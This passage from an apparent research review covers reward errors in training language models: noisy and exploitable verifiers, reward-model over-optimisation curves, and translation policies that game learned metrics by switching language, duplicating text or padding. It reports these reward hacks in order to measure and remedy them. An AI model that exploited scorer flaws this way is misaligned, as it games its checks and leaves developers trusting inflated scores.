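Plesner and colleagues saw a similar split when language models predicted unit test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, so the difference probably came from what they wrongly accepted. However, the researchers did only one training run with each judge and did not establish what the policy had exploited.

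Not all real false positives are exploitable. In a comparison of weak and repaired tests for MBPP described by Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. For example, a missing test for an empty list lets through some programs that mishandle that case, but it may not give the policy a general way to earn rewards without solving the problem.

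### Good enough or destructive

In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Plesner and colleagues. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers to math problems with wrong answers that a language model had written. Gupta and Joshi report that the average drop in score across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the references replaced to 9.8 points with all of them replaced.

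When Plesner and colleagues flipped a problem's results in one encounter, they usually left them correct in the next. Zhu and Kang studied wrong reference answers, which stay wrong throughout training. Each time the question comes up, the verifier rejects the right answer and rewards the same wrong one, which language models are also likely to give. J is therefore negative on that question throughout training, even if its average over all questions is high. Cai and colleagues' correction assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. It failed on these labels even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the references.

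| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, whole group | All results for a problem flip on one occasion | Slower learning, with little loss at moderate rates |
| Random, single outputs | One program's result flips | Slower learning, with a larger loss in a fixed number of steps |
| Systematic, avoidable false negative | The verifier rejects one format | A delay while the policy changes format |
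| Systematic, tied to the question | A wrong reference | A loss that grows with the number of wrong references |
| Exploitable false positive | The verifier accepts any answer with a certain phrase | A plateau or a collapse |

The largest loss Zhu and Kang report is surprisingly small for a policy trained entirely on wrong references. One reason is that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. The choice of model may matter too. In a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH problems, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Qwen's training data may have included the test problems, since Qwen could complete the text of 54.6% of them when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

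A model that already knows the answers can look very tolerant of noise. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several measured progress on these same problems. The studies therefore provide stronger evidence that certain errors cause a collapse than that a given error rate is safe.

### Measuring errors during training

Most published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, often from a different model. Training depends on the error rates on the policy's own outputs, which change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting these rates at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward. More frequent measurements would show when an error begins to spread.

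A developer could save a sample of outputs every 50 steps, have people or a much stronger verifier judge them, and calculate p among the wrong outputs and q among the right ones. Huang and colleagues did something similar, having GPT-4o judge answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, though they reported the average reward instead of separate error rates. The sample needs enough wrong outputs to estimate p. If the policy is right 90% of the time, 1,000 outputs include only about 100 wrong ones, and a measured false-positive rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

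Precision is a poor substitute for a verifier's error rates because it also depends on the policy's accuracy. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a precision of 69% when a fifth of the answers are right and 99% when nine tenths are. Plesner and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between their two judges because each had scored only its own policy's outputs. Scoring a shared set of outputs with both judges would have separated the quality of the judges from the quality of the policies.

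If p and q stay roughly constant while true accuracy rises, the errors behave like noise, and longer training or a correction may be enough. If p rises with the reward, the policy is probably learning to trigger false positives. The developer should then be able to find what the wrongly accepted outputs have in common, repair the verifier, and resume training from an earlier checkpoint.

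## Which reward stays accurate as training goes on?

The accuracy of a verifier, a reward model or a learned metric changes as the policy's outputs change. Each update moves the outputs towards whatever the scorer rates highly, so agreement with human judgments on a fixed set of outputs is weak evidence of how accurate the scorer will be during training.

### Accuracy before training, quality after it

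In experiments with synthetic labels, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Two equally accurate reward models could produce quite different policies.

The link between a reward model's benchmark score and its results is much stronger if the policy never changes. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 outputs from a fixed model, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. They then trained policies on 17 reward models with PPO. The worst reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped, mainly when they were built on a different model from the policy.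 The team reported the best checkpoint of each run, so these results would not show a decline later in training.

Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem objective mismatch. Reward-model training, policy training and final evaluation each use a different measure of success, and developers tend to assume that all three measures rise together. One of their examples is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program).

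### The over-optimisation curves

Stiennon and colleagues found that human preference fell while a reward model's predictions kept rising, but tracing such curves in detail takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score.

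The curves followed two simple formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

The score starts at zero, and one unit is a standard deviation of the true scores. A larger α makes the score rise faster at the start, and a larger β makes it decline earlier and more steeply. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score under best-of-N peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4, or picking the best of about 150 outputs. It falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to a KL of 16.

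Reinforcement learning declines more gradually than best-of-N. Its gains disappear at about 7.4 times the KL at which they peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. It also uses far more KL to achieve the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

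Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train on them for longer before quality fell. More data also helped, although the researchers found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved them substantially, but training on the same data four times was no better than training on it once. A policy five times as large gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

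Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training pairs. If longer answers were always better in those pairs, for example, the reward model would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. If its score were the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, each extra point of reward would bring half a point of true quality on average, so quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the reward.

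Their set-up leaves out the errors in human labels, because the stand-in's labels were correct by definition.

### What later work changed

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but they over-optimise as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to GPT-4's judgements of policies trained this way. The formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in KL, but a curve quadratic in d (the square root of KL), the shape of the best-of-N formula, did about as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, in DPO and in selection among finished outputs.

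*Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces the decline to errors among the highest-scoring outputs. It analyses hypothetical scorers that reverse the order of either the best or the worst outputs. When the errors are at the top, results can look acceptable at a small KL, but the win rate collapses as KL grows. These errors may barely lower benchmark accuracy. A scorer that reverses the order within only the top tenth still ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, because both outputs fall in the top tenth only 1% of the time. Strong optimisation against that scorer would favour the worst outputs in the top tenth over the best.

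The missing formula for data arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and KL)

where M is the number of comparisons. The reasoning starts from the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs, so they contain no information about the rest. The best of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. Each additional comparison is therefore worth less than the one before.

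The formula implies that developers should increase the KL budget only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, justifies roughly doubling it. The formula gives a ceiling on the budget but does not predict how far quality falls when a policy exceeds it.

When a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak quality for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fitted that model's results almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished outputs and did not train a policy, so the rule for the KL budget still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

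### Translation after BLEU

Machine translation is a useful case for comparing how rewards fail because researchers have tried many kinds there. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) tuned translation models for four language pairs on either BLEU, smoothed for single sentences, or the learned metric BLEURT. The table shows two of the pairs.

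| Reward | German to English: BLEU | German to English: BLEURT | Japanese to English: BLEU | Japanese to English: BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 0.167 | 28.8 | 0.154 |
| BLEU | 31.0 | 0.164 | 28.9 | 0.174 |
| BLEURT | 28.9 | 0.195 | 20.8 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU by less than a point for every language pair. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT much more, but for Japanese it lowered BLEU by 8 points.

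Shu and colleagues conclude from human judgements that BLEURT training made translations convey meaning more fully and accurately, but their figures support this only weakly. On accuracy of meaning, crowd workers preferred the BLEURT-trained models to the BLEU-trained ones in 27% of cases and the reverse in 23%. BLEU training did better when each was compared with the original models. Workers preferred the BLEU-trained models in 26% of cases and the originals in 16%, while for BLEURT the figures were 24% and 22%. Each comparison covered at most 150 sentences, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

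*Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya, 2022) trained a German-to-English model with each of eight metrics in turn as the reward, and scored the results with all eight. Training on BLEU improved only BLEU and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and lowered the other six scores. Training on chrF improved all eight, so another fixed formula can be a better reward than BLEU.

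STS BERT, a model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same, was the best reward overall. Its correlation with human ratings of translations was 0.61, compared with 0.86 for BLEURT, the second-best reward. The best reward was again not the one that agreed most with people on existing translations, although no people judged the new translations. Both teams used the reward itself to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, so neither study shows what happens once reward and quality diverge.

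### A reward model with 99.5% accuracy

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a later project on Chinese video subtitles, shows that divergence clearly. The team trained a preference reward model on pairs of English translations, one by GPT-4o and one by the small Qwen model they wanted to improve, and always labelled GPT-4o's as better. The reward model learned to pick GPT-4o's translation 99.5% of the time, but this was an easy test because it only had to recognise which model wrote each translation.

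As the Qwen model trained on this reward, its score rose steadily and its translations looked normal in length. But it began adding content that was not in the source. According to GPT-4o's ratings, the gap in quality between its translations and GPT-4o's narrowed at first and then widened. A model that imitated GPT-4o's translations did better.

To keep the reward model accurate, RIVAL retrains it after each round of policy training. The new pairs compare GPT-4o's translations with the current policy's, along with some older outputs. The table shows the results on subtitles. GPT-4o's own translations were rated 4.00.

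| Model | GPT-4o's rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, original reward model | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, after one refresh | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| RIVAL, after two refreshes | 3.53 | 66.5 |

One refresh helped considerably. After another refresh, GPT-4o's rating fell, but the score from CometKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference, still rose slightly. A developer who tracked only CometKiwi would have missed the decline in GPT-4o's rating.

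To steady the training, Li and colleagues had the reward model also predict a translation's BLEU score. They tested this on a standard translation benchmark. For English to Chinese, three rounds with the preference reward alone lowered BLEU from 31.5 to 30.1, while adding the predicted BLEU raised it to 39.4. CometKiwi finished at 71.9 without the predicted BLEU and 72.6 with it. But CometKiwi had also risen in every round with the preference reward alone, and the team did not test the predicted BLEU on subtitles, where the decline had occurred, so the evidence that BLEU prevents such a decline is indirect.

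### Fluent text in the wrong language

Quality-estimation metrics, which are learned metrics that need no reference translation, are attractive for languages with few human translations. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used a leading one, Google's MetricX, as the reward for an 8-billion-parameter translation model. MetricX predicts human ratings and does not learn from preference pairs.

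The policy soon learned to write in the wrong language. In one example, a Korean translation scored −2.4 on MetricX's scale from −25 to 0, although the task was to translate into Chinese. XCOMET, another learned metric, gave the same translation 97.9 out of 100. A much smaller policy learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also score a translation against a reference, and it apparently treated the repeated text as a reference.

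Liu and colleagues added two checks. A language detector gave any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. A word-alignment score compared words in the source and translation, and penalised missing or extra content. The table gives results for translation from seven languages into many others. Here, XCOMET scores text in the wrong language as zero, and spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. The first two columns of figures cover all measured outputs.

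| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With only the language check, XCOMET rose but spBLEU fell below its starting value, because the policy padded its translations (the reference translations averaged 62 tokens). Word alignment corrected the length, but it also rewarded words copied straight from the source, so the team needed another program to find and mask those words.

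Human judges confirmed that the full reward improved the translations. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translations in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. From English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model's in 51% and the original model's in 10%.

### Preferences or trained scorers in general?

The subtitle reward model was trained on preference pairs and MetricX on ratings, yet policies exploited both. In mathematics, a policy also exploited a small verifier trained to check answers. This kind of failure can therefore happen without preference training. The common factor seems to be that a trained scorer is applied to outputs unlike its training data. For example, MetricX's training data presumably included few translations into the wrong language, so training did little to teach it to penalise them.

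Preference training could still make the problem worse. The pairwise loss lets scores drift upwards, as they did in ReMedy, and the subtitle pairs came from just two writers. But none of these experiments trained one scorer on ratings and another on comparisons of the same outputs, so they do not separate the effect of preference training from that of narrow data.

A fixed formula isn't trained, so the policy's outputs can't drift away from its training data, but a policy can still exploit its errors, as the planted verifier faults showed. BLEU has one safeguard because it gives its highest score to a copy of the reference. If the reference is good, BLEU is accurate at the top of its scale, where *Chasing the Tail* finds that errors do the most damage. It would also give a Korean translation a score near zero when the reference is Chinese. BLEU is weaker at ranking ordinary outputs that differ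 from the reference.

A policy trained on BLEU should therefore stop improving early, while one trained on a learned scorer should improve more and then risk collapse. The translation results fit this pattern, but the BLEU runs were short. Ordinary references are also a weak safeguard. In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, quality peaked sooner when summaries were selected by ROUGE than when they were selected by a reward model.

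### What the remedies cost

A KL penalty is easy to add, but it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality at any given KL distance, although they warn that other settings might give a different result. The MetricX run collapsed despite a penalty with β at 0.01. Raising the share of wrong-language outputs from 7.7% to 92.4% can take a KL of as little as 2.1, if nothing else about the outputs changes. At that β, the penalty for this shift is about 0.02, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1. OpenAI's successful summarisation policies moved much further, to a KL of 14 and 18, so a KL limit strict enough to prevent the change of language could also have prevented their improvements.

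Refreshing the reward model deals with the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final quality. Four rounds would add 1.39 × β × d, and doubling that gain would take sixteen rounds. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test. Each round also needs new labels and another training run for the reward model. The subtitle project generated its labels automatically by always marking GPT-4o's translation as better, which works only while the policy is worse than GPT-4o.

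Combining several rewards protects a policy only if they fail on different outputs. Averaging MetricX and XCOMET would not have caught the Korean translation, because both scored it highly. Combining different kinds of rewards takes more compute and some tuning. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on word alignment from 20 to 25, average spBLEU on their validation set fell from 19.7 to 16.7.

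A fixed check is often the easiest remedy, and the language check reduced wrong-language outputs from 92% to 4%. But developers have to discover a fault before they can write a check for it, and the policy may then exploit another, as it did with padding. Using BLEU as an anchor covers more kinds of error, but it needs references and pulls the policy towards their wording.

### A test at equal distance

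An experimenter could test which reward stays accurate longest by training three copies of one policy under the same conditions, each on a different reward. One copy would train on BLEU with good references. The other two would train on the scorers described earlier, which are identical except that one learned from people's ratings and the other from the same people's comparisons.

The experimenter would save each copy at the same KL distances, such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and ask new raters, who aren't told which is which, to compare its outputs with the starting policy's. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 800 independent comparisons (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level). Three rewards at five distances would need about 12,000, less than a fifth of the number OpenAI collected for its summarisation study. Harmless changes of style also increase KL, so the height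 of each curve's peak matters as well as the KL distance at which it occurs.

If quality falls at a similar distance with both trained scorers but levels off with BLEU, the problem is with trained scorers in general. If it falls at a much shorter distance with the preference model than with the ratings model, learning from comparisons is at least part of the cause. Repeating the runs with scorers retrained on new labels would show how much of the lost quality can be recovered.
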